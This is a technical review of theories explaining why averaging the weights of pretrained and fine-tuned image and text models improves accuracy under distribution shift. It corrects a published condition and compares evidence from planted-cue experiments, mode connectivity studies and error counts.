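A shared feature appears once in each model's count, so $n_s+n_s'$ already includes it twice. Under weight averaging it gets 4 votes, so it adds 2 more to the numerator. It contributes the square of its votes, 16, to the variance, so it adds 14 more under the square root. Under output averaging, a shared spurious feature gets 2 votes, so it adds nothing extra to the numerator and 2 more under the square root.

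The large penalty of 14 makes shared spurious features costly for weight averaging. Proposition 6 is meant to say when shared invariant features outweigh this cost. It considers two models of equal size, and writes $\rho_v$ for the fraction of each model's invariant features that the other also uses and $\rho_s$ for the same fraction of spurious features. As printed, it states that weight averaging is better exactly when

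$$\frac{\rho_v}{\rho_s}>\frac{3(1-p)\,n_s}{n_v}.$$

This condition cannot be right. At $p=1$, spurious features carry no information after the shift, yet the right-hand side is zero. Weight averaging would then outperform output averaging whenever the models shared any invariant features, even if they also shared all their spurious ones.

The printed condition also fails in less extreme cases. Suppose $n_v=10$, $n_s=20$ and $p=0.9$, and the models share 1 invariant and 2 spurious features, a tenth of each kind. The ratio of the two fractions is 1 and the printed threshold is 0.6, so weight averaging should do better. But the formulas that supposedly imply the condition give $t=3.20$ for weight averaging and $t=3.62$ for output averaging.

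Both methods are almost perfectly accurate in that example, so a smaller one shows the practical difference better. Suppose each model has 2 invariant and 4 spurious features, and the two models share 1 invariant and 2 spurious features. The ratio is again 1, and the printed threshold is again 0.6. An exact count gives an accuracy of 82.5% for weight averaging and 89.6% for output averaging. Either model alone reaches 84.3%, so averaging the weights lowers accuracy here.

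We can find a better condition by comparing the two formulas when the overlaps are small. To first order,

$$\frac{t_{\text{weight}}}{t_{\text{output}}}\approx 1+\frac{(1-p)n_s\,\rho_s+n_v\,\rho_v}{(1-p)n_s+n_v}-3\rho_s.$$

The fraction is the benefit from the shared features' larger average signal, and $3\rho_s$ is the cost of the added randomness. Weight averaging wins if the ratio exceeds 1, which requires

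$$\frac{\rho_v}{\rho_s}>3+\frac{2(1-p)\,n_s}{n_v}.$$

With 10 invariant and 20 spurious features at $p=0.9$, the threshold is 3.4 rather than 0.6. A milder shift raises it, to 5 at $p=0.5$. The required ratio is lower for larger overlaps. If the models share 2 of their 20 spurious features, then under the full formulas, weight averaging does better when they share at least 3 of their 10 invariant ones. The required ratio never falls below 1, so according to these formulas, two equally large models must share a greater fraction of their invariant features than of their spurious ones for weight averaging to outperform output averaging.

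The formulas are approximations for large numbers of features, and they can rank the methods wrongly when there are few. In Example 3 they give $t=1.52$ for weight averaging and $1.63$ for output averaging, although weight averaging is slightly better by the exact count. The normal approximation is inaccurate there because one shared feature accounts for half of the spurious votes.

Lin and colleagues' qualitative conclusion still holds after these corrections, since shared invariant features favour weight averaging and shared spurious features generally favour output averaging. But to do better than output averaging, weight averaging needs a much larger imbalance between the two kinds of shared features than Proposition 6 suggests.

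### Do real models share mainly invariant features?

Lin and colleagues conjecture that two models are likely to learn many of the same invariant features but different spurious ones, because a task has few invariant features and many spurious ones, and each model learns only a limited selection. They also cite studies in which ordinary fine-tuning always learned some of the invariant features for its task, even when spurious ones were available. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof.

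The argument makes it plausible that $\rho_v$ is larger than $\rho_s$, but when the overlaps are small, the corrected condition requires $\rho_v$ to be more than three times $\rho_s$. The argument that the models learn different spurious features is also weaker for WiSE-FT than for models trained separately. Some of the evidence Lin and colleagues cite comes from networks with different random starting points. A fine-tuned CLIP model may keep many of the zero-shot model's spurious features, so $\rho_s$ could also be high.

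A direct test would have to measure how much each model relies on each feature, which is hard for real photographs. Researchers know which features are invariant in artificial data, but weight averaging needs models that stay close to a common pretrained model, and Lin and colleagues had no suitable one for such data.

They therefore tried an indirect test with the zero-shot CLIP model and the version fine-tuned on ImageNet. They compared the two kinds of averaging on two groups of datasets. The first was the five ImageNet variants, on which both models should have learned useful invariant features for the same classes. The second group consisted of four datasets with other classes:

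- Places365, with 365 kinds of scene
- Stanford Cars, with 196 classes of car, mostly defined by make, model and year
- the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD), with 47 textures such as "banded" and "dotted"
- Food101, with 101 kinds of food.

A model fine-tuned on ImageNet should learn little about what distinguishes one type of car from another. Lin and colleagues infer that the two models share few invariant features for these tasks, so weight averaging should have no advantage. Weight averaging was better than output averaging on the ImageNet variants but, as predicted, no better on the other four datasets. The corrected condition implies the same prediction, because in the formulas weight averaging cannot outperform output averaging if $\rho_v$ is close to zero.

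The test is only suggestive, because the overlap is inferred from the choice of dataset rather than measured, and the two groups differ in other ways that could each produce the same pattern. Fine-tuning on ImageNet makes the model better at recognising ImageNet's classes, but it may make it worse at recognising cars or textures. The fine-tuned model could then be much less accurate than CLIP on the second group, and this gap may affect the two ways of averaging differently, whatever features the models share. The second group also needs a different final layer, since a classifier for ImageNet has no outputs for most of its classes.

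A stronger test would keep the task fixed and vary how many spurious cues the models share. Researchers could plant known spurious cues in images and fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model on them, giving some pairs of copies the same cues and other pairs different ones. They could then compare weight averaging with output averaging for each pair. Under the toy model, weight averaging should lose its advantage as the models share more of these cues.

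### Later comparisons

More recent results suggest that the two methods often differ little, and that weight averaging is not always better. *Discovering Physical Directions in Weight Space* (2026) compares them on networks that simulate physical systems. A plain average of two specialised networks' weights gave an overall error of 0.165, and a plain average of their outputs gave 0.164. Using a few simulation steps to choose the mixing proportions reduced the error to 0.133 for both methods, so the proportions mattered far more than the choice between weights and outputs. The task has no classes, so it does not test the voting argument.

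In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), weight averages slightly outperformed output averages when the models had continued training from the same pretrained model. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) describes weight averaging as often competitive with output averaging for fine-tuned models. It attributes this to models fine-tuned from the same base often ending up in one region of parameter space where the loss is roughly convex, curving upwards like the inside of a bowl.

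Convexity of the loss in the weights guarantees that averaging two models' weights gives a loss no higher than the mean of their losses. Averaging any two models' logits has the same guarantee, because the standard classification loss is convex in the logits. Convexity alone therefore cannot explain why weight averaging would beat output averaging. The account by Lin and colleagues in *Spurious Feature Diversification* (2023) predicts when each method should win, but *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) still described it as unclear why averaging weights works so well.

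## Controlled experiments with planted features

Lin and colleagues also tested their explanation on artificial images in which they had planted spurious features. Averaging the outputs of two networks raised accuracy under shift when the images contained many independent spurious features, but not when they contained only one. This supports the explanation for output averaging. WiSE-FT averages weights, so it also requires that two networks relying on different features still work well when their weights are averaged. Experiments by other researchers give mixed evidence on this.

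### Digits with coloured patches

Lin and colleagues built their dataset, MultiColorMNIST, from a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image contains a digit and 32 patches, and each patch has one of ten colours. The digit's shape is the invariant feature because it determines the label. In training, the colour of every patch also reveals the label. For example, when the digit is a 5, the first patch is always white and the second is always yellow. At test time, each patch keeps its usual colour with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes one of the ten colours at random. The patches change independently, as the spurious features do in the toy model.

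Each network had two layers and 64 hidden units. The two networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights, and the results are means over 20 seeds. At $p=0.8$, the networks scored 48.6% and 49.3%, and the average of their outputs scored 55.3%. The gain over the better network was largest for moderately severe shifts. It was 6.9 points at $p=0.7$, but only about 2 points at $p=0.5$, where the networks made few errors, and under 3 points at $p=0.9$, where the patches carried little information.

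In a separate run, Lin and colleagues averaged the outputs of up to 16 networks. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Networks averaged | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7 | 49.3 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 78.9 | 56.0 | 29.9 |
| 4 | 84.4 | 62.0 | 32.7 |
| 8 | 85.6 | 63.5 | 33.7 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 64.9 | 34.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first four networks. At $p=0.8$, they add almost 13 points, and the next twelve add only about 3.

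In the comparison dataset, SingleColorMNIST, all the patches in an image carry the same cue, and averaging two or more networks brought no gain. At $p=0.8$, a single network scored 27.9% and an average of 16 scored 27.8%. The networks and training were the same as for MultiColorMNIST, so the gain there cannot be a general effect of combining networks with different starting weights. It depends on the images containing several cues that can fail separately.

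### What the networks rely on

The SingleColorMNIST scores also show that those networks ignored the digit. At every tested value of $p$, the scores were within about half a percentage point of $1-0.9p$, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the colour.

We can estimate how many patches a MultiColorMNIST network uses by comparing its accuracy with that of a simple classifier. This classifier ignores the digit, looks at a fixed number of patches, and gives each patch one vote for the class its colour indicates. At $p=0.8$, a patch indicates the true class with probability 28% and each of the nine wrong classes with probability 8%. Counting the possible votes gives the following accuracies.

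| Patches that vote | Accuracy at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 7 | 48% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 14 | 66% |
| 32 | about 89% |

A single network therefore does about as well as a vote among 7 patches, the average of two networks about as well as 9 or 10, and the average of 16 about as well as 13 or 14. If two networks each used 7 patches, with none in common, their average should have reached about 66% rather than 55%. The networks probably use many of the same patches, or rely on some patches much more than on others. Either would also explain why the gains level off far below the 89% that all 32 patches could provide.

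The digit seems to matter little here too. The networks match a vote among about 8 patches at $p=0.7$ but only about 6 at $p=0.9$, whereas a network that also used the digit should hold up relatively well as the patches become less reliable.

MultiColorMNIST apparently has almost no invariant signal, which limits what the experiment can show about the theory. In the example of the brown dog on grass, averaging helps because the misleading cues weaken each other, so the animal's shape determines the prediction. In MultiColorMNIST, averaging helps because each patch is still slightly informative after the shift, and combining more patches makes the prediction more reliable. The toy model also predicts this gain, since $t=(1-p)\sqrt{n_s}$ when a classifier has no invariant features. But it is a different benefit from the one in the example, and it would disappear at $p=1$, when the colours carry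 no information.

Lin and colleagues also tested which patches each network uses by turning one patch black at a time and measuring how much the network's predictions changed. Each network responded to its own subset of the patches, while the average responded to more patches than either network. The second result is almost automatic for output averaging, because a patch that affects one network's output will usually affect the average too. The first is more informative, because it shows that networks with the same training data can learn to use different spurious features just because their initial random weights differ.

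The experiment shows that real networks, trained in the usual way, can behave as the toy model predicts. It cannot show that photographs meet the model's assumptions, because the dataset was designed to meet them. Spurious features in photographs may fail together, differ in how easy they are to learn, or point mainly to a few similar classes. Unlike in WiSE-FT, the networks were trained from scratch, and the experiment averaged their outputs rather than their weights.

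### When weights can be averaged

Lin and colleagues left weight averaging on MultiColorMNIST to later work for lack of a suitable pretrained model, since networks trained from separate random weights usually cannot be averaged. Researchers study this problem by moving in a straight line from one network's weights $\theta_A$ to the other's $\theta_B$ and measuring the loss $L$ along the way. The height of the barrier between the networks is

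$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_A+\alpha\theta_B\big)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_A)-\alpha L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

Two networks are linearly connected, or have linear mode connectivity, if the barrier between them is close to zero. A WiSE-FT model lies on the line between the two networks' weights, so a high barrier would make it inaccurate. CLIP and its fine-tuned version are clearly linearly connected on ImageNet, because averaging their weights gives a model slightly more accurate than either.

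*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes two known ways to obtain linearly connected networks. The first is to train a single network briefly, make two copies, and continue training each copy with the data in a different random order. For two common image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, five passes through the data before copying are enough. The second is to train two networks separately and then reorder the hidden units of one to match those of the other. Reordering does not change what a network computes, but it can remove the barrier between the two networks. Researchers had to make one type of network 32 times wider to remove the barrier completely.

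The copying method may make it possible to test weight averaging on MultiColorMNIST without a large pretrained model. The explanation of WiSE-FT requires networks that are similar enough to average but still rely on different spurious features. Copies with a long shared training history may also rely on the same patches, in which case averaging would combine few different spurious features.

### Text classifiers with different strategies

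Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that text classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model cannot always be averaged successfully. They studied versions of BERT, a pretrained language model, that differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning. One hundred of these were fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

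A classifier can do well on this task by answering "yes" whenever the two sentences contain the same words. This shortcut fails for "the doctor paid the lawyer" and "the lawyer paid the doctor". A diagnostic test set called HANS contains many such pairs.

Juneja and colleagues measured the barriers between all pairs of classifiers on ordinary MNLI examples. The classifiers fell into two groups, with low barriers within each group and higher ones between them. The groups had almost the same accuracy on MNLI but very different accuracy on the HANS pairs.

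| | Classifiers | Mean accuracy on MNLI | Mean accuracy on HANS word-overlap pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 88 | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| Smaller group | 12 | 83.9% | 9.6% |

The smaller group relied mainly on which words appeared. The larger group took more account of grammar but also used a shortcut, accepting any sentence that formed a grammatical part of the other. The two groups therefore relied on different spurious features. Under the theory of spurious feature diversification, averaging should help most in this case. Instead, averages between the groups tended to fall on a barrier, where accuracy dropped even on ordinary examples.

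The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. One hundred classifiers trained to recognise paraphrases also formed two groups, but the groups scored almost the same on the diagnostic test, 0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a grammar task, only one of 48 classifiers fell outside the main group. RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but longer pretraining, showed no clear groups on MNLI, although some barriers were about as high as before. The groups may therefore result from BERT's relatively short pretraining rather than being a general property of fine-tuned models.

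Juneja and colleagues suggest that such barriers may explain why weight averaging has worked less well for text classifiers than for image classifiers. Their result does not transfer directly to WiSE-FT, because they interpolated between two fine-tuned models that had moved away from the pretrained model in different directions, whereas WiSE-FT interpolates between the pretrained model and a single fine-tuned one. The line between those two is usually shorter, and a barrier between two fine-tuned models does not imply one between either of them and the pretrained model.

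### A planted cue that survives fine-tuning

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, used planted cues to study pretrained and fine-tuned image networks. For one dataset, they added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs and made its position depend on the class. They could then remove the box, move it to a random position, or keep it and swap the photograph behind it. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same set of changes leaves both unaffected.

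The researchers first compared networks trained on images with the box and networks trained without it. The first kind relied on the box and the second on the photograph. No straight path of low loss connected them, even after the researchers reordered the hidden units. A curved path did, but that doesn't help with averaging, because the average of two networks lies on the straight line between them.

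They then took networks trained with the box and fine-tuned them on images without it. The outcome depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With a high learning rate, the network stopped relying on the box, but a barrier appeared between its old and new weights. With a low or medium rate, there was usually no barrier, but the network still relied on the box.

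In a further experiment, 60% of the original training images had the box, and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without it. The table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the class indicated by the box, so a high score means that the network classifies by the box rather than the photograph.

| Fine-tuning | No box | Box in the usual position | Box in a random position | Usual box, different photograph |
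|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Low learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Fine-tuning that creates a barrier | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks recognised about three quarters of the photographs without a box. But when a box appeared in the wrong place, they usually predicted the class that its position indicated. The last row shows the results of a method that Lubana and colleagues designed to stop networks from relying on the box. It raises the loss on the line between the old and new weights, and trains the network to represent images with and without the box similarly. The resulting network hardly responded to the box.

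The deliberate barrier was the more important part of the method for removing the cue. Without it, the score in the last column rose from 8.8% to 24.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.6% to 81.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Without the other part, the networks still largely stopped following the cue, but in a few cases they overcorrected and tended to avoid the class it indicated.

These results pose a problem for the diversification account of WiSE-FT. If gentle fine-tuning preserves the features that a pretrained network relies on, then fine-tuned CLIP may still have most of CLIP's spurious features. If fine-tuning instead replaced those features with very different ones, averaging the two models' weights might not work well.

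The conflict is not strict, though. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that networks with a barrier between them must work differently, but they say that linearly connected networks could in principle work differently too. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that two networks cannot be linearly connected if they rely on features of different complexity, where a more complex feature needs a more complicated boundary to separate the classes. The proof shows that linearly connected networks must activate matching hidden units on the same inputs, which is impossible if their features differ in complexity but may be possible if the features are equally complex.

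Lubana and colleagues doubt that this exception matters in practice, because they expect training to find all the equally simple features in the data. MultiColorMNIST provides evidence against that expectation, since its 32 patches are equally informative and apparently equally simple, yet each network relied on only some of them. Lin and colleagues stopped training after 5,000 steps, and the networks might have come to rely on more patches with longer training, which matters because Lubana and colleagues' argument is about the eventual result of training. But fine-tuning in practice also stops after a limited time.

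### Whether features survive averaging

Suppose that two networks are linearly connected and do rely on different features. Their average could still lose those features if the changes to the weights interfered with each other. The best evidence that this need not happen comes from Zhou and colleagues, who looked inside averaged networks. At each layer, a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features at that layer. Write $f^{(\ell)}(\theta)$ for the features at layer $\ell$ of a network with weights $\theta$. For linearly connected networks, they found that

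$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)\;\propto\;\alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B)$$

holds approximately at almost every layer. In words, averaging the weights gives nearly the same features as averaging the two networks' features, apart from their overall scale. They call this layerwise linear feature connectivity.

They tested the relation on three image datasets with several kinds of network, using both copied networks and networks with reordered hidden units. For each test image, they measured the angle between the two sides of the relation. The angle was close to zero for mixing proportions of 25%, 50% and 75%. The features of the two original networks were not closely aligned, so the result was not a trivial consequence of averaging nearly identical networks. The relation failed for separately trained networks that were not linearly connected.

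This supports the claim that a weight average can use the features of both originals. It also explains why connected networks average safely. If the relation holds at the last layer, the averaged network ranks the classes in the same order as a weighted average of the two networks' outputs. When both originals give the true class the highest score, the average does too, so it can be wrong only where at least one original is wrong. If each original has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, the average's error rate is at most $2\varepsilon$.

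Zhou and colleagues used ordinary test images, without a distribution shift, so their results need not contradict the toy model, in which weight averaging can beat output averaging. The two methods would always make the same predictions if the relation held exactly at the last layer for every image. In the toy model, it is exact for ordinary images, because all the features indicate the true class and the two methods give scores in the same proportions. The methods diverge only when some features indicate other classes. Repeating the measurements on shifted images would show whether real networks behave the same way.

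Their experiments also don't show which features the networks had learned. The copied networks differed only in the randomness of their later training, and the data contained no planted spurious cues to test whether one network relied on a cue that the other didn't use.

### Networks that share some of their features

These findings fit together if fine-tuning mostly keeps the pretrained model's features and adds a few new ones. The shared features would keep the two models linearly connected, and the new ones would still make them different.

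In the experiments by Lubana and colleagues, when all of the original training images had the box, the network learned nothing useful about the photographs, and fine-tuning on images without the box produced a barrier even at a low learning rate. When only some of the images had the box, the network also learned to use the photographs, and gentle fine-tuning did not produce a barrier. Shared useful features may therefore be what allows the old and new weights to be averaged. The results for the text classifiers are harder to explain this way, because the classifiers all came from the same pretrained model and presumably had much in common.

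Sharing also reduces the diversity that averaging benefits from. We can measure this effect by counting votes in the toy model. Suppose the pretrained model has 2 invariant and 3 spurious features, and fine-tuning keeps all of them and adds new ones. In the weight average, each old feature has 4 votes and each new one has 1. The accuracies for $p=0.9$ are as follows.

| Features that fine-tuning adds | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Weight average |
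|---|---|---|---|
| 3 spurious | 86.5% | 80.6% | 87.8% |
| 1 invariant and 3 spurious | 86.5% | 91.7% | 91.5% |

The first row reproduces the WiSE-FT pattern under distribution shift. Fine-tuning lowers accuracy, but the averaged model is more accurate than either the pretrained or the fine-tuned model. The new spurious features help because they have just enough influence to outweigh the old ones in some close cases, even though fine-tuning adds no invariant features. But the gain over the pretrained model is only 1.3 points. Two models of the pretrained model's size that shared no features would together reach 97.3%. In the second row, the averaged model is no better than the fine-tuned model.

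Partial sharing can therefore reconcile successful weight averaging with spurious feature diversification, but the gain in the toy model is small. CLIP's mean gain on the ImageNet variants was larger, almost 5 points over the zero-shot model. Either fine-tuning changes CLIP's features more than this example assumes, or something other than diversity contributes to the gain.

The experiments with the box cannot distinguish between these possibilities. They average weights, but each image has only one planted cue, so averaging has nothing to diversify. The MultiColorMNIST experiments use many cues but do not average weights.

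## What the predictions of real image models show

Lin and colleagues found many images that CLIP and its fine-tuned version both misclassify but their weight average classifies correctly. They call these cases FalseFalseTrue. These corrections fit their theory, because two models misled by different spurious features can make different mistakes, which averaging weakens. But other causes are possible, and counting the corrections does not show that spurious features caused the errors.

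### Counting the corrected errors

Lin and colleagues sorted the images in ImageNet and its five variants into eight groups by whether the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model and their average were each right. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 1,000 images.

| Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Average | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 445 |
| right | right | wrong | 5 |
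| right | wrong | right | 85 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 65 |
| wrong | right | right | 60 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 40 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 30 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 270 |

Here the pretrained model classifies 600 images correctly, the fine-tuned model 550 and the averaged model 620. The averaged model therefore classifies 20 more images correctly than the better of the two original models, a gain of 2% of the dataset.

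To find out which images produce the gain, Lin and colleagues defined a measure called ImproveContri. For a group of images $G$ in a dataset $D$, it is

$$\text{ImproveContri}(G)=\frac{C_{\text{avg}}(G)-\max\{C_{\text{pre}}(G),\,C_{\text{fine}}(G)\}}{|D|},$$

where $C$ is the number of images in the group that a model gets right. In the example, the two originals are both right or both wrong on 750 images. Each original gets 450 of these right and the average gets 475, so they contribute 2.5%. On the other 250 images, exactly one original is right. The pretrained model gets 150 of these and the average only 145, so they contribute −0.5%. The two contributions always add up to the total gain.

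The 2.5% comes from the 30 joint errors that the average corrects, minus the 5 images that both originals get right and the average gets wrong. Lin and colleagues subtract these newly wrong answers to allow for chance. Neural networks are nonlinear, so averaging their weights can change some answers unpredictably, and a few joint errors will become correct by luck. The newly wrong answers made up about 0.5% of every dataset. Corrected joint errors were much more common, especially under distribution shift.

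### How much of the gain they explain

On some variants, the joint errors that averaging corrected exceeded its whole gain, even after the allowance for chance. As in the example, averaging reduced accuracy on images that exactly one original got right. Lin and colleagues name these variants inconsistently, as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A in two places but as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch in another. The models' accuracies suggest that ImageNet-A is correct.

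| Dataset | Gap between the two originals (points) | Gain of the average over the better one (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 13.0 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 9.0 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 12.0 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 13.1 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| ObjectNet | 3.4 | 4.3 |

To exceed the whole gain, the corrected joint errors would have to make up more than 5.7% of ImageNet-Sketch but only 2.4% of ImageNet-A.

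On images that only one original gets right, the average is also more likely to do worse than the better original when the gap between the two is large. Suppose that on 20% of the images in ImageNet-R, exactly one model is right. Given the 12-point gap, CLIP alone must be right on 16% of all images and the fine-tuned model alone on 4%. The average must then get more than 80% of these disputed images right to beat CLIP on them. On ImageNet-Sketch, the same calculation gives a threshold of only about 55%. Such images can therefore make a negative contribution even if the average usually follows the model that is right. Lin and colleagues attribute the losses to the fine-tuned model's overconfidence, which lets it dominate the average even when it is wrong.

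How important the joint errors seem also depends on the baseline. ImproveContri compares the averaged model with the better of the two original models. Compared with the fine-tuned model instead, the averaged model gains 9.2 points across the five variants. Lin and colleagues report that on 10.6% of a variant's images, on average, the fine-tuned model is wrong but both CLIP and the averaged model are right. All other changes must then add up to a loss of 1.4 points, so the averaged model loses more of the fine-tuned model's correct answers than it gains by correcting joint errors. Against this baseline, the gain comes from recovering what CLIP already got right.

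Corrected joint errors may also be more common under shift because there are more joint errors to correct. The fine-tuned model classifies 81.3% of ImageNet correctly, so joint errors can make up at most 18.7% of the dataset. On ImageNet-A they could make up as much as 50.2%. Dividing the number of corrected joint errors by the total number of joint errors, rather than by the size of the dataset, would show whether the average corrects a larger share of them under shift.

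The allowance for chance is also only approximate, and could be too small or too large. On ImageNet-A, the accuracies imply that joint errors outnumber jointly correct answers by 13.5% of the dataset, so random changes would affect more wrong answers than right ones. But changing a wrong answer helps only if the new answer is the true class, while any change to a right answer makes it wrong.

A more accurate classifier will usually get some images right that two weaker ones both miss, even if it is not a combination of them. A useful control would be a single network with the same accuracy as the averaged model. If it corrected just as many of the shared errors, higher accuracy alone would explain the count.

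### What could have corrected the errors

Lin and colleagues' GradCAM heat maps suggest that CLIP and the fine-tuned model use different features, but they show only where the features are, not whether they are spurious. In the example of the brown dog on grass, the dog's shape and fur occupy the same part of the image, so a map that highlights the dog cannot show whether the model uses the invariant shape or the spurious fur colour.

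The corrected errors do not settle this either, because averaging can correct a joint error whenever two models favour different wrong classes, whatever the reason. Suppose each model gives the true class a score of 0.4 and a wrong class a score of 0.6, and picks the wrong class at random from $m$ similar ones. The average is right unless both models pick the same wrong class, so it corrects a share of $1-1/m$ of the joint errors, which is half with two similar classes and 90% with ten. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, so two models could easily confuse an image with different similar classes without any spurious feature being involved.

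WiSE-FT might also correct some errors because averaging weights changes how a network combines its features. A two-class test would separate this effect from the scattering of wrong answers, because output averaging can never correct an error that both models make when there are only two classes. Researchers could run this test on existing models by comparing, for each image, only the scores of the true class and one similar wrong class.

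| Why WiSE-FT corrects joint errors | Output average with two classes | Weight average with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| The originals favour different wrong classes | Corrects none | Corrects about as many as chance would |
| Averaging weights changes how features combine | Corrects none | Corrects more than chance would |

A similar check is possible with all 1,000 classes. If the same wrong class scores higher than the true class in both models, it also scores higher in their output average. Any such image that WiSE-FT classifies correctly is therefore one that output averaging would get wrong.

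If the weight average still corrected many errors in the two-class test, the example of the dog, the cow and the camel would describe only part of what happens in WiSE-FT. This would not refute Lin and colleagues, because in their toy model weight averaging can correct such errors when the original models share invariant features.

Researchers could edit the images to test whether spurious features caused the errors, which neither check would show. If CLIP stops predicting "cow" when they remove the grass, and the fine-tuned model stops predicting "camel" when they recolour the fur, then different spurious features caused the two models' errors.

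### Models trained differently make different errors

Evidence beyond heat maps also supports the idea that image models can differ in the features they use. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 image classifiers. They paired a standard network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with networks trained more or less differently. Some differed only in their random starting weights, while others had a different architecture, training objective or dataset. Most comparisons used networks of similar accuracy, between 74% and 78% on ImageNet, to separate the effect of different training from that of a better model.

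The more the two networks' training differed, the more often exactly one of them was right, and the more it helped to average their outputs. The ResNet-50 scored 76.5%, and the zero-shot version of ALIGN, which like CLIP was trained on images and text, scored 75.5%. Averaging their outputs gave 83.4%. Even a much weaker model could help, as when a small zero-shot CLIP model with 63.3% accuracy raised a ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 77.7%.

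This was partly because differently trained networks had different strengths. CLIP tended to do better on human-made objects and the ResNet-50 on nature. Each was also more confident on images that it alone got right, so the average usually matched the correct model's prediction. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had to adjust the networks' confidence levels to get the best results from averaging, which suggests that overconfidence can be a problem for output averaging too.

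In a direct test of the features, a simple classifier trained on a mixture of features from two networks was more accurate than one trained on the features of either network alone, even though the mixture contained no more features in total. Networks whose training differed more also complemented each other better. Pairs that differed only in their starting weights needed 2,304 features on average to reach 76% accuracy, while pairs trained on different datasets needed only 512. The networks in a pair therefore shared some features, but each also had features the other lacked.

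This is good evidence that a model like CLIP and a model trained only on ImageNet use different features. It is weaker evidence about WiSE-FT, because the fine-tuned model starts from CLIP and may keep most of its features. The experiments also measured accuracy on ImageNet, where spurious features are useful too, so the gains do not show which kind of feature the networks added. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues assumed that averaging cannot correct a joint error, and attributed their gains to images that only one of the two networks classified correctly. Different features can therefore produce large gains without any FalseFalseTrue cases.

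### Differences between training runs

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain weight averaging without distinguishing spurious from invariant features. Their method, DiWA, averages the weights of models from separate fine-tuning runs. For $M$ such models, they split the expected squared error of the average into four parts:

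$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}+\text{locality}.$$

The bias is the error of the mean prediction over all possible training runs. The variance measures how much predictions change from run to run, and the covariance measures how far the models deviate in the same direction. The locality term is small if the models' weights are close, because weight averaging then behaves like output averaging. Averaging reduces the effect of the variance, most when the models' deviations are unrelated, but leaves the bias unchanged.

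Ramé and colleagues connect these terms to two kinds of distribution shift. Under diversity shift, the model sees new kinds of input, such as paintings instead of photographs. Training does little to determine the model's answers on such inputs, so the answers vary between runs and averaging helps. Under correlation shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. All the models have learned the old relation, so they share a bias that averaging cannot remove.

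This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues' prediction that averaging helps when spurious correlations break, but their experiment with coloured patches, MultiColorMNIST, is consistent with both accounts. In training, all the patches in an image indicated the same class, so a test image with contradictory patches was a new kind of input under Ramé and colleagues' definitions. The networks could disagree about it, and averaging helped. With a single colour cue, the networks all relied on it, so they agreed and averaging did not help. The decomposition fits both results once we know how much the networks disagree, while Lin and colleagues' theory explains the difference by the number of separate cues.

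Ramé and colleagues found that weight averaging failed on ColoredMNIST, an older dataset in which the link between colour and label reverses at test time. This does not decide the matter either, because Lin and colleagues would not expect averaging to help on a dataset with only one colour cue.

A better test would use several cues that are sometimes wrong in training, with enough data for every combination of cues to appear often. The test images would contain the same combinations but with weaker links to the label. If Ramé and colleagues' assumptions hold, all the networks should learn nearly the same relation, so averaging should help little. Lin and colleagues' theory predicts a gain if the networks still rely on different cues.

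The accounts differ more clearly for WiSE-FT itself. Ramé and colleagues assume that all the models come from the same kind of training process and so have the same bias. A zero-shot model and a fine-tuned one do not. If their biases are $b_1$ and $b_2$, their variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, and their covariance $c$, the expected squared error of their output average is

$$\left(\frac{b_1+b_2}{2}\right)^2+\frac{v_1+v_2+2c}{4}.$$

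Averaging can now reduce the bias too. In the example of the brown dog on grass, one model always gives "cow" a misleading 0.6, and the other always gives "camel" 0.6. The squared error on these two classes is 0.36 for each model but 0.18 for their average, although nothing varies between training runs. The main thing spurious feature diversification could add to a variance-based explanation is that it also covers consistent errors that differ between the two models.

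Researchers could measure how much this matters by fine-tuning CLIP many times and averaging the resulting models, which would remove most of the variance from fine-tuning. If averaging the averaged model with the original CLIP still brought a large gain, differences between fine-tuning runs could not be the main cause.

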